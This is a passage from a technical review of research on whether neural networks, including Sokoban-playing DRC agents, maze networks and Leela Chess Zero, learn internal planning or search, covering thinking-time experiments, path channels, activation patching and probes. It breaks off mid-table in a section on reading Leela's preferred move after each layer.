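A similar process can produce a large gain in a task that has no actions. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, gave recurrent networks strings of zeros and ones. For each position, the network had to output 1 if the number of ones so far was odd and 0 if it was even, so 1001 becomes 1110. In each iteration, the networks repeated the same block of four convolutional layers. After training on strings of 32 digits, networks that ran for 9 to 11 iterations solved 25% to 35% of strings with 40 digits. With more iterations, recurrent networks solved over 90%. In one example, the output became correct from left to right, much as it would if someone kept a running count.

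There is nothing to plan in this task, because it has no actions whose consequences the network could predict. Yet the gain is far larger than the DRC's five percentage points.

Feed-forward networks with 68 layers could combine digits from as far apart as recurrent networks with 16 iterations, but did much worse on the longer strings. Even feed-forward networks with 132 to 528 layers solved at most 53% of the 40-digit strings. The gain from extra iterations therefore does not come only from combining more distant digits. The recurrent networks' repeated block had evidently learned a procedure that kept working when it ran for longer. A gain from extra time is good evidence of such a procedure, but the procedure may be as simple as counting.

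### Larger mazes, and running for too long

Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks to mark the shortest path through 9-by-9 mazes, then tested them on 13-by-13 mazes. An answer counted only if every square was correct. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more iterations raised this to over 70%.

In one maze, the network's output after four iterations showed two routes leaving the start. By the seventh iteration, only the correct one remained. The network may have been choosing between two plans, but a simpler rule would also solve this maze, because the researchers generated their mazes with only one route between any two squares. The rule closes every open square that has just one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal, and repeats. The dead ends shrink from their tips until only the solution is left. Larger mazes tend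 to have longer dead ends, so they need more repetitions. The rule never predicts where a move would lead, and it is impossible to tell from the outputs alone whether the network used it.

Running a network for too long can make a correct answer wrong. In the same maze, the output stayed correct for two iterations before a few squares flipped. Schwarzschild and colleagues took each network's answer from the iteration when it was most confident, so their accuracy figures partly hide this decline. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues returned to this problem, which they call overthinking, in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022).

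The 2021 networks received the maze only once, before the first iteration. One safeguard is to feed the original problem back in at every iteration, as the DRC does with the encoded board. The network in *Looped Actor* does this too, scales its updates to keep the activations bounded, and stops once its output has settled.

### When spreading distances counts as planning

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. To find routes through a maze, give the goal a distance of 0 and every other square a very large number. Then repeatedly update each square x by

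d(x) ← 1 + min d(y),

where the minimum runs over the open neighbours y of x. After n rounds, every square within n moves of the goal has its correct distance. The player can then follow a shortest route by always moving to the neighbour with the lowest number. A network could carry out one such round per layer. Guez and colleagues cite the Value Iteration Network, one of the DRC's rivals in their comparison, as a network designed to mirror dynamic programming.

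The distance map counts as planning under the definition of choosing an action by assessing its predicted consequences. Each neighbour y is a square that a move from x would reach, and taking the minimum compares those moves. This is planning without search, because the network never generates several complete routes and selects one. The signal in the corridor, by contrast, shows only that two places connect. If the network then pushes because it has learned to associate a reachable box with pushing, it has used a distant feature of the current board but has not compared courses of action.

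The distinction is clearer in Sokoban because a push changes which squares are open. In the two-box level, the nearer box stands between the player and the corridor, so a map of walking distances on the current board would show the far box as out of reach. The corridor opens only after the player pushes the nearer box up, so a planner has to work out distances on the board as it would be after that push. Spreading signals across the current board would not be enough for this, even with more ticks.

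### Computation in reinforcement learning

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some decision problems require a minimum amount of computation. Let t(n) and g(n) be limits on the number of steps a policy may compute for an input of length n, where g grows more slowly than t/log t. Then there is a problem that a policy can solve optimally within a constant multiple of t(n) steps, but on which every policy limited to g(n) steps earns arbitrarily less reward. They also proved that a limited policy can match the best one on all its training tasks and still do arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer tasks. The proofs build on a classic result in computer science that computers can solve more problems when given substantially more time.

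These theorems concern the amount of computation, whether or not it involves looking ahead. A related theorem in *Looped Actor* uses tasks in which the agent takes only one action, so there is no sequence of moves to plan. Most states are easy, but a few are hard and require more computation. For large inputs, a policy that adjusts its computing time to the state needs at most cn + 1 steps on average, where c is a constant. An equally successful policy that always runs for the same time needs more than n² steps.

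Ghugare and colleagues trained agents whose networks repeated a small recurrent block before each action. Across 31 tasks, agents generally performed better with more repetitions, in some cases improving up to tenfold between one repetition and ten. Each network trained with the same number of repetitions it later used, so the experiments did not test whether giving an already trained network more time helps.

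One of the largest differences came in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips the colours of its neighbours and the player must produce a target pattern. On a 4-by-5 board, the network with ten repetitions solved 72% of its training tasks, while a residual network of the same depth with about five times as many weights solved 0.3%. But the order of the presses does not affect the final pattern, so a player can find the right switches by solving a system of equations. The network may have learned something closer to solving these equations than to looking ahead through a sequence of presses.

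An agent that computes more might also do better because it collects more useful data during training. To check this, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second network on data that one agent had collected. When the agent used one repetition and the second network used five, the second network performed much better despite learning from the same data, so the benefit came mainly from what the network could compute.

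They also measured when during a task the extra computation mattered. The agent followed a one-repetition policy for n moves before switching back to a five-repetition policy, and they calculated how much reward it lost as a result. In a box-moving task, the lost reward peaked in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero once most boxes were in place. A planner would show this pattern, since early mistakes can be hard to undo, but so would a network that extracts features, if a board with many misplaced boxes is harder to interpret.

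### Agents that learn how long to compute

The network in *Looped Actor* repeats a transformer block up to 16 times, stopping early if its action probabilities barely change between loops. On the Sokoban levels it solved, it averaged about six loops with one push remaining and more than ten with 19 remaining. On the levels it failed, the number of loops had no meaningful relation to the number of pushes remaining.

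Probes could also predict future pushes of an optimal solution from the network's activations. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push, from 30% to 45% for the fourth, and only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth. The later loops mostly helped with the nearest pushes, whereas we would expect them to help more with distant ones if each loop extended a plan a little further into the future. The activations did contain some information about the distant future, since a probe on the network's input reached only 16% for the sixteenth push.

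*Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) trains networks to decide when to stop computing and act. After each refinement, the network outputs a probability of acting now. Rewards train this probability together with the choice of action, and a penalty discourages long computation. Across 12 tasks, the networks used an average of 3.3 of a possible eight refinements. They scored higher than the best network with a fixed number of refinements on seven tasks, tied on one and did worse on four. On two of those four, the best fixed network made only one refinement per decision. One of the 12 tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, involves no sequence of actions, so the time a network learns to spend on a decision is a poor measure of how much it plans.

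### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Four controls would help to distinguish planning from feature extraction and settling. The table gives the result that each explanation most naturally predicts.

| Control | More complex features | A settling memory | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the solution while keeping the board equally complex | The gain stays about the same | The gain stays about the same | The gain grows, unless the plan skips routine moves |
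| Start the level with a memory that has already settled | The gain remains | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Delay the consequences of a bad first push on otherwise similar boards | The delay itself makes no difference | The delay makes no difference | Later consequences require more thinking steps |
| Train a feed-forward network of equal depth | It performs about as well | It performs about as well without waiting | It may do as well or worse |

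Researchers have only partly tested the effect of solution length. *Looped Actor* relates the number of loops to the remaining pushes, and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared the DRC's gain on levels of different difficulty. However, levels with longer solutions usually differ in other ways, such as the number of boxes still to place. The commenter's longer corridor would keep the strategy the same, but signals would have further to travel. A better test would make the player walk back and forth over the same few squares, which adds moves without increasing the distance signals must travel.

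To test whether extra computation helps by letting the network's memory settle, an experimenter could let the network run on one level and then switch to another before its first move. The memory might still contain a plan for the old level, so the switch itself could hurt performance. FAR AI's pauses in the middle of levels avoid this problem but cannot rule out that the memory settles after each push.

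The evidence on delayed consequences is also indirect. In levels that the DRC solved only with thinking steps, it took longer to place the first three boxes when it had those steps than when it didn't, while the time to place the fourth barely changed. This suggests that the extra steps made it less greedy. A more direct test of planning would need pairs of levels in which the same push causes trouble after, say, three moves in one and twelve in the other.

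Several studies have compared recurrent networks with feed-forward networks of equal depth, with mixed results. In the study by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the recurrent networks did better on larger mazes at every depth tested. At 44 layers, they solved 30% of the mazes and the feed-forward networks solved 23%. In one of the box-moving tasks of Ghugare and colleagues, the recurrent and residual networks scored almost the same, at 99.6% and 98.8%. The looped network in *Looped Actor* solved about twice as many Sokoban levels as a transformer with 16 separate blocks, but the two had nearly the same average on 20 robot tasks.

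Repeating a block can help, though not in every task, and the advantage is not specific to planning. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, recurrent networks, which carry their state forward, needed fewer layers than non-recurrent ones both in Sokoban and in predicting the next piece of text on web pages. On text, a two-layer recurrent network matched the best non-recurrent network, which had 16 layers.

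### Why a null result does not rule out planning

A network may gain nothing from extra time because it has already solved the problem. The maze networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues solved over 97% of small mazes with their usual number of iterations, and further iterations slightly lowered their accuracy. On larger mazes, extra iterations substantially improved the accuracy of the same kind of network. An experimenter who tested only small mazes would have missed this benefit.

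A network may also be unable to use the added steps. If training always stops after a fixed number of iterations, the network isn't trained to preserve a good answer beyond that point, and its activations may drift outside their range in training. Extra steps could then improve some plans and damage others. In the replication by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, thinking steps made the DRC fail some levels it had solved without them, but it also solved about three times as many that it had previously failed. If the losses had equaled the gains, the overall solve rate would have stayed the same even though thinking time changed the result on many levels.

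Reducing the number of ticks can help to interpret a null result. If a network gets worse with fewer ticks but no better with more, it probably completes a useful computation in its usual time. If neither change matters, the repeated ticks probably contribute little to its choices, although a plan could still form within a single tick. However, a sudden reduction can also disrupt a network that has always run for longer. *Looped Actor* avoided this problem by training separate networks with 4, 8 and 16 loops. Those with 4 or 8 loops solved substantially fewer Sokoban levels than those with 16, so the later loops helped, whether by comparing future moves or by extracting features of the board.

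## Finding the planning procedure in the network's weights

Probes and interventions can show that the DRC represents a plan and acts on it, but not how it arrived at the plan. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the procedure in the network's weights, which are the same for every level. They traced how a DRC(3,3) trained for Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study starts, lengthens and abandons paths, and how it turns a path into a move. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

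### Channels that store directions

Each of the network's three modules outputs 32 numbers for every square. The map of one of these numbers across the whole board is called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and found 20 that each represent pushing a box in one direction. In a box-right channel, strong activation on a square means the agent will later push a box right from there. A route is a chain of such squares, which may run through a box-right channel, continue in a box-down channel and end at a target. Ten more channels do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 mix several directions, for a total of 59 "path channels".

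When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the two pushes in different channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover steps 10 to 50. Until the first push happens, its short-term channel suppresses the short-term channel for the second. Once the first box has passed, the second push moves from a long-term channel into a short-term one.

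The path channels follow future moves much more closely than the present board. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations, first from what currently occupies a square and then from that plus the moves later made there. For the box channels, adding future moves raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations from 0.21 to 0.66, which still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of the rest may reflect routes that the network built and then dropped, since these would not appear in a record of its moves.

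To test whether the channels affect behaviour, the researchers edited activations at 10,000 points during play and tried to change the agent's next action.

| What the researchers edited | How often the agent took the new action |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
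| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
| Box moves, using a probe from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
| Agent moves, using a probe from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of planning, because those channels only pass on a decision. The agent's path channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. The probes did worse than the channels because, as Taufeeque and colleagues explain, a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with future moves.

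The network turns a box's path into an action in stages. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the weights copy the box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent's channels also build a path from the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the direction on the agent's current square and spread it across the board, where the final layers read it.

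The path channels also carry the plan from one step to the next. In another experiment, the researchers erased what the network had worked out earlier by replacing the contents of chosen channels with what it would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty state. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

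Most of this information travels in the modules' outputs, h, rather than their memories, c. When the researchers replaced c with its average value at the start of every step, performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to h, the network solved no levels. The DRC's play therefore doesn't depend mainly on a slowly settling memory. But the 21% loss is larger than the whole gain from thinking time, so settling could still account for part of that gain.

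### How a path grows, stops and loses

The encoder starts short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent. These segments are then extended by kernels, the 3-by-3 blocks of weights that connect channels across neighbouring squares. In a box-right channel, a forward kernel passes activation from a square to the one on its right, where the box would be after the push, and a backward kernel passes it to the square on the left, where the box would have been before the push. Paths therefore grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activation to a channel for a different direction. These have smaller weights, so a path tends to continue straight until it meets an obstacle.

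A path stops growing at a target or an obstacle. Walls also produce negative activation, which counts against a move. (Some channels use the opposite signs, but in this description positive activation always means support for a move.) The extension kernels multiply both positive and negative activation, so both spread along a path. A collision at the far end can therefore weaken the whole path back to its beginning.

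In the short-term channels, each direction active on a square reinforces itself and suppresses the others. As an invented example, suppose that "down" has a strength of 0.55 and "right" 0.50, and that each update multiplies a direction's strength by 1.2 and subtracts 0.4 times the other's. After one update the strengths are 0.46 and 0.38, and after four they are 0.38 and 0.05. The fifth would push "right" below zero, and from then on "down" grows unopposed. A small lead can therefore decide between two routes. The long-term channels have no such competition, so plans for later are not suppressed.

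Taufeeque and colleagues followed the process in a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target. The sketch shows the shape of the routes but not the exact size of the level.

```
$ → → ↓
↓     ↓
↓     ↓
→ → → .
```

By the second tick, pieces of both routes appear near the box and the target, and "down" and "right" are about equally strong on the box's square. Over the next few ticks, the kernels lengthen the pieces from both ends and add the turns. At the sixth tick, "down" wins on the box's square because the network's weights reinforce it slightly more than "right". The extension kernels then strengthen the rest of that route, and the path is complete by the eighth tick. The network acts after every third tick, so it settles on the box's route only as it chooses its second move.

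When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network did not settle on either. This confirms that these connections select the route.

### Backing out of a dead end

In one level on a 20-by-20 board, the network replaced a blocked path with another. A chain growing backward from the target reached a fork, where it could go straight or turn. The weights favour straight lines, so it went straight until it hit a wall, then turned and hit a second wall. Negative activation from the second wall spread back along the chain and weakened the branch at the fork, which allowed the other branch to grow. Within 12 ticks, the new branch had joined the chain from the box.

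The researchers then forced the activation at the second wall to be positive. The chain no longer retreated, and the network's plan ran straight through the wall. They repeated the intervention across 512 levels, wherever a planned move had lost more than half its activation in one step after the activation at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is unsurprising, because negative activation in the short-term channels also comes from the competition between directions and from rules that stop boxes getting stuck.

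The network drops a move from its plan because of a collision that would happen several squares later, and removing the signal of that collision usually keeps the move in the plan. This is better evidence that the network evaluates its plans than examples in which one decoded route replaces another.

### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They believe these channels influence the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, and that the network uses them as heuristics on harder levels. They also could not explain what determines which box the network pushes next. The network sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Moving an obstacle slightly, or the agent by one square, can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

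Even the explained part is less regular than the description suggests. The extension kernels show a clean pattern when averaged over many channels, but most individual kernels do not match it. The experiments also tested the parts separately. A stricter check would be to write the whole described procedure as an ordinary program and count how often it chooses the same moves as the network.

The main parts seem to recur in other networks. The researchers trained four more DRCs from different random starting weights and found short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels in all of them. Most also showed the competition between directions. Because there were so many channels, the researchers labeled them with an automatic method, which agreed only moderately with their own labels on the original network.

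They also looked at when the competition appeared during training. Let s be the average weight connecting a direction's channels to themselves and x the average weight connecting them to other directions. The measure

(s − x) / (|s| + |x|)

reaches 1 when every direction reinforces itself and suppresses the rest. It rose from −1 to 1 by about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The DRC of Guez and colleagues could already solve most ordinary levels at about that point, so the timing fits a mechanism that the network needs for competent play, although the two networks come from different training runs.

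Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, checked the main results of Bush and colleagues in another way, by testing whether AI agents could rediscover them. They gave groups of agents a trained Sokoban network, but no web access, and asked them whether the network forms internal plans. They had divided the results into 11 findings, and counted a finding as recovered only if the agents' report supported it with experiments. Over three runs, the agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They recovered 99.1% of those on probing, 63.9% of those on how plans form and change, and 60.5% of those on interventions.

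The agents did not find that the network plans from both ends, but this is only weak evidence against that claim because they were generally better at probing than at explaining mechanisms. Their successes lend some support to the probe results, but the agents may have known what to look for. The study by Bush and colleagues appeared in April 2025, and the agents' underlying models had knowledge cutoffs between January 2025 and January 2026. Chung also co-wrote that study. The list of findings omits the path channels and the kernels, so the experiment does not independently check the account based on weights.

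### Comparison with bidirectional search

A classical bidirectional search works forward from the starting position and backward from the goal until the two sides meet. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the DRC with the usual components of a search.

| Component | Classical bidirectional search | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Each one records the player and all the boxes | Separate paths for each box and the agent, spread over squares and modules |
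| Transition model | Gives the positions that each move leads to | Extension kernels activate the next square, and walls produce negative activation |
| Choice of what to explore | A fixed order or an estimate of promise | Straight lines before turns, with a pull towards boxes and targets up to 10 to 15 squares apart |
| Choice of plan | Compares the cost of complete paths | Activation strength decides between directions on each square |

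The transition model is the closest match, but the kernels don't produce a complete future board. Extending each box's path separately is not enough to solve the two-box level from earlier, where one box has to move before the other's route opens. The account doesn't explain how the network makes one box's path depend on another's.

The match with a value function is looser. Each step in this version of Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, but activation strength does not follow this pattern. The researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and wrote both into the network's starting state with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route, whose last stretch gained higher activation from the straight-line kernels. It chose the shorter route when three squares were missing from the longer one and still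 two from the shorter one.

The network therefore selects the route that connects first and most strongly. This is usually a short route, because each pass through a module extends a path by only one square. The path channels do not represent a route's length as a penalty, so the bias towards short routes comes from how fast paths grow. The network's separate value estimate probably does take length into account. Taufeeque and colleagues think it likely counts the active squares in the path channels, but they did not test this.

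The DRC's activations also fade with distance, whereas a search program can store a long path as reliably as a short one. On zigzag levels, the network succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones. To run it on these boards, the researchers had to replace its final layers with a small probe that predicts the next action. When they multiplied the weights that update the modules' outputs by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level, which it had failed before.

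A simplified calculation shows why this helps. If activation falls to 85% of its strength with each square, only 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%, remains after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 turns 0.85 into 1.02, so the path no longer fades. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 1.19, so activation would keep growing. The real network became unstable at 1.4. On a 40-by-40 board, its plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

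### The claim of a learned optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that there are mesa-optimisers that act in an environment, and that this network is one. They argue that it has an internal planning process and a value function that differs from the training reward, though only in harmless ways. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser, but say it has only "sort of a value function".

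If search requires comparing whole plans by their predicted outcomes, the evidence does not establish that the network searches. The competition takes place square by square, and the competing strengths do not measure how much reward each plan would bring. No one has shown the network comparing two complete solutions to a level, such as solutions that place the boxes in different orders.

But that requirement may be too strict. A breadth-first search that stops at the first path to reach the goal doesn't compare complete paths either, and computer scientists still call it a search. It generates candidate paths and tests whether they reach the goal, exploring them in an order that ensures the first one to succeed is also the shortest. The DRC does something similar for a single box. It extends several routes, withdraws those that run into walls, and keeps one that connects the box to a target.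 For a box's route, the positive activation from targets and the negative activation from walls also come close to the internal objective that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser.

Calling this optimisation sets a low bar. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post by a researcher at FAR AI, examines how a maze network's output changed between iterations. The network seemed to fill in dead ends, much like the simple maze rule described earlier. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points, but of little use for studying more capable systems. Each maze had only one route, so the network never had to choose between successful ones. The DRC makes such choices and also acts on them, which brings it closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. The evidence supports calling the DRC a learned optimiser of box routes,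 but not yet of solutions to whole levels.

This answers much of a commenter's 2024 question on *Pacing outside the box* about whether extra thinking time gives the DRC anything more than better features of the current board. Repeated ticks let the network extend chains of future moves, abandon some and select among the rest, and changing those chains changes its actions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not rule out multi-step heuristics. The later work makes that alternative less distinct from search, because the network searches by applying simple local rules many times.

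The work does not show how much of the gain from thinking time comes from this process. The ablations measured how many levels the network solved, or whether a particular path survived, but not how many more levels it solved with extra thinking time. An experimenter could prevent negative activation from spreading back from walls, then repeat the forced-step test on the same levels. If extra time helps mainly by letting the network back out of dead ends, most of the gain should disappear.

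## Look-ahead in chess networks that compute a move in one pass

The neural network inside Leela Chess Zero passes a position through 15 layers once and assigns a probability to each legal move. Like the feed-forward Sokoban network of Guez and colleagues, it keeps no state, so forced thinking steps cannot change its answer. An experimenter could feed the last layer's output back into the first, but the first layer never received such input in training, so a poor result would be weak evidence about planning.

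Researchers have instead studied what happens within the single pass. They alter the activations on squares where pieces would land in later moves, and check whether this changes the move the network chooses now. They also read out the move it would choose if it stopped after each layer, which gives it less computation than usual rather than more.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ran the first of these tests in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela's network without its outer search. The network's design makes this easier because it is a transformer that keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads pass information between squares. The final score of a move depends only on the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network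 might also store later moves on the squares those moves involve.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Strong players choose many moves without calculating, so ordinary positions are a poor test of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both players. They counted each side's turn as a separate move, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's next turn is the third.

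The researchers discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple associations were probably enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that the full network failed, because it might have been following any of many wrong lines and they would not have known which future move to look for. For the same reason, they wanted puzzles in which the opponent had one clear reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

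In a post about *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner recalls that earlier tests on ordinary tactical puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. The results became much cleaner once the team left out puzzles that the weaker network could solve. This selection did not guarantee a positive result, since it depended on which puzzles the networks solved, not how they solved them. But it does limit the conclusion to puzzles of this kind. Jenner's impression is that the same mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

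The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

### Activation patching on one position

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move loses a piece, so it makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

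Activation patching is a way to find where a network holds the information a choice depends on. It uses a second position that differs slightly from the first. For this puzzle, the test goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability p of the knight move.
2. Run it on an altered position that differs only on h6, and save the activations. A piece on h6, for instance, would block the rook's check.
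3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations for one square with the saved ones. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the knight move, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall.
5. Repeat this for the other squares and layers.

A large fall means that the network needed information from that square at that layer, and that the alteration had changed this information. If the two positions differed in many ways, patching would have an effect almost everywhere, so Jenner and colleagues used small changes. They generated many at random and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. This focused the test on what Leela takes into account and the weaker network misses.

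As expected from the design, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, because the input differs only on that square. Patching g6 has the largest effect in the late layers, also as expected, because the network computes the knight move's score from that square. In the middle layers, however, h4 becomes important, although no piece would land there until White's next turn.

The same pattern appeared across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle, which averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This control is demanding because it uses whichever square had the largest effect in each puzzle, rather than one fixed in advance.

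The square of the opponent's reply had no similar effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

### Attention heads that link present and future squares

If the network uses information about h4 to choose a move to g6, some component must carry that information between the two squares. An attention head assigns a weight to each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, which sets how much information one square receives from another. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

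In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The result is unusually specific, since the network has about 1.5 million such weights, but in most puzzles the effect was smaller or absent.

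Other heads follow the rules of piece movement. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that mainly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, out of 360. The network might use them to compute what a piece could do after a later move. In the example, a rook head could pass on what a rook on h4 would attack.

To test this, the researchers blocked the flow of information out of the third move's landing square in the heads for the piece that would move there. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so there were further consequences to compute. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect. The network therefore seems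 to use information about what the piece could do from its future square. This is closer to assessing consequences than merely representing a future move.

### A probe for the next turn

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. For each square y, it computes

P(t₃ = y) ∝ exp((U h_y) · (V h_{t₁})),

where t₁ and t₃ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, h_y is the list of activations for square y, and U and V are matrices that the researchers train. The formula has nearly the same form as the one by which an attention head computes its weights. A second probe of the same kind predicts which square the piece comes from.

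The probe's accuracy for the landing square reached 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe cannot have computed the answer by itself. The 92% is partly due to the selection of puzzles, which all have a predictable continuation that Leela plays correctly.

In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner tells Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Removing the information that the probe reads often spoils the network's play, but so do random changes to the activations. Researchers had used probes to change the planned moves of Sokoban networks, but Jenner's team had no way to use theirs to make Leela switch from its best move to a chosen alternative. The causal evidence in chess comes from the patching and the attention heads, which do not depend on the probe.

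### Familiar lines or look-ahead

A commenter on Jenner's post argues that a network could produce all these results by recognising familiar sequences of forcing moves. It might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is in the corner, another piece covers the king's escape square and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as an enemy knight that guards h4 or a bishop that can retreat to h6 to block the check. Such a network's choice of move would also depend on information about h4, so patching that square would damage its play even if it never followed the line move by move.

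The commenter accepts that the network has general knowledge of how pieces move, but the disagreement is about new combinations. Suppose that in training no piece had ever blocked this kind of checkmate. The commenter expects a pattern recogniser to play the knight move even when a piece can block the mate, whereas a network that looks ahead would follow the line and detect the block.

Jenner replies that there are many possibilities between memorising one arrangement of squares and running a general algorithm. A network might learn about a blocked checkmate only on h4, along the whole h-file, for rooks on any file, or for bishops too. He places Leela somewhere in between. The same heads work across a broad range of positions, which is evidence against Leela having memorised a separate rule for each. But Jenner also doubts that Leela runs a general algorithm that simply combines move prediction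 with an evaluation of each position.

The commenter proposes training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate, with one tactical pattern left out of the checkmate data but kept in the move data. A network that looks ahead should still predict checkmates that use this pattern, because it can find the moves and examine the final position. Jenner expects that if the pattern is narrow, a network would pass this test whether or not it looks ahead, since the two outputs would share most of their layers. The experiment would therefore need a broad pattern, and even then a network might pass because of shared features.

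*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports tests of another network, which was trained to imitate moves. The network reliably followed the rules in positions very different from its training data, and often chose sound moves. It only partly adapted its strategy to the variants Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and Horde, which gives one side a mass of pawns. Memorised positions cannot explain these results, but a network can apply the rules to a new position without looking ahead.

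### Lines of five and seven moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests of Jenner and colleagues to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares their moves land on, numbering each new square in order. In a puzzle labelled 112, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, and the third move lands on a different one. In a puzzle labelled 123, all three moves land on different squares.

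Results differed greatly between the puzzle groups. Head L12H12 mattered most in group 112, while patching individual heads had little effect in groups 122 and 123. Among longer puzzles, patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in group 11223 but barely any in group 11233. In both groups the opponent's first reply is a capture on the same square, so the difference comes from later moves.

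Some of these patterns recur at different distances. If the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves elsewhere, the square of that next move tends to matter, whether the sequence covers moves one to three or three to five. L12H12 can also carry information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network applies similar mechanisms at several distances. Memorising a separate rule for every whole line would not obviously produce this regularity. But L12H12 is more important in lines that end in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, is more important in lines that do not, which also fits a collection of specialised patterns.

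Cruz reports that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching that move's square had a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz also says that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### The preferred move after each layer

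Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a method called the logit lens to read out the move that Leela would choose at each depth. They removed the contributions of all later layers, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and fed the result into the layers that normally produce the move probabilities. This gave 16 players, one for the input and one for each layer, which then played a tournament.

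| Where the move comes from (layers counted from 0) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
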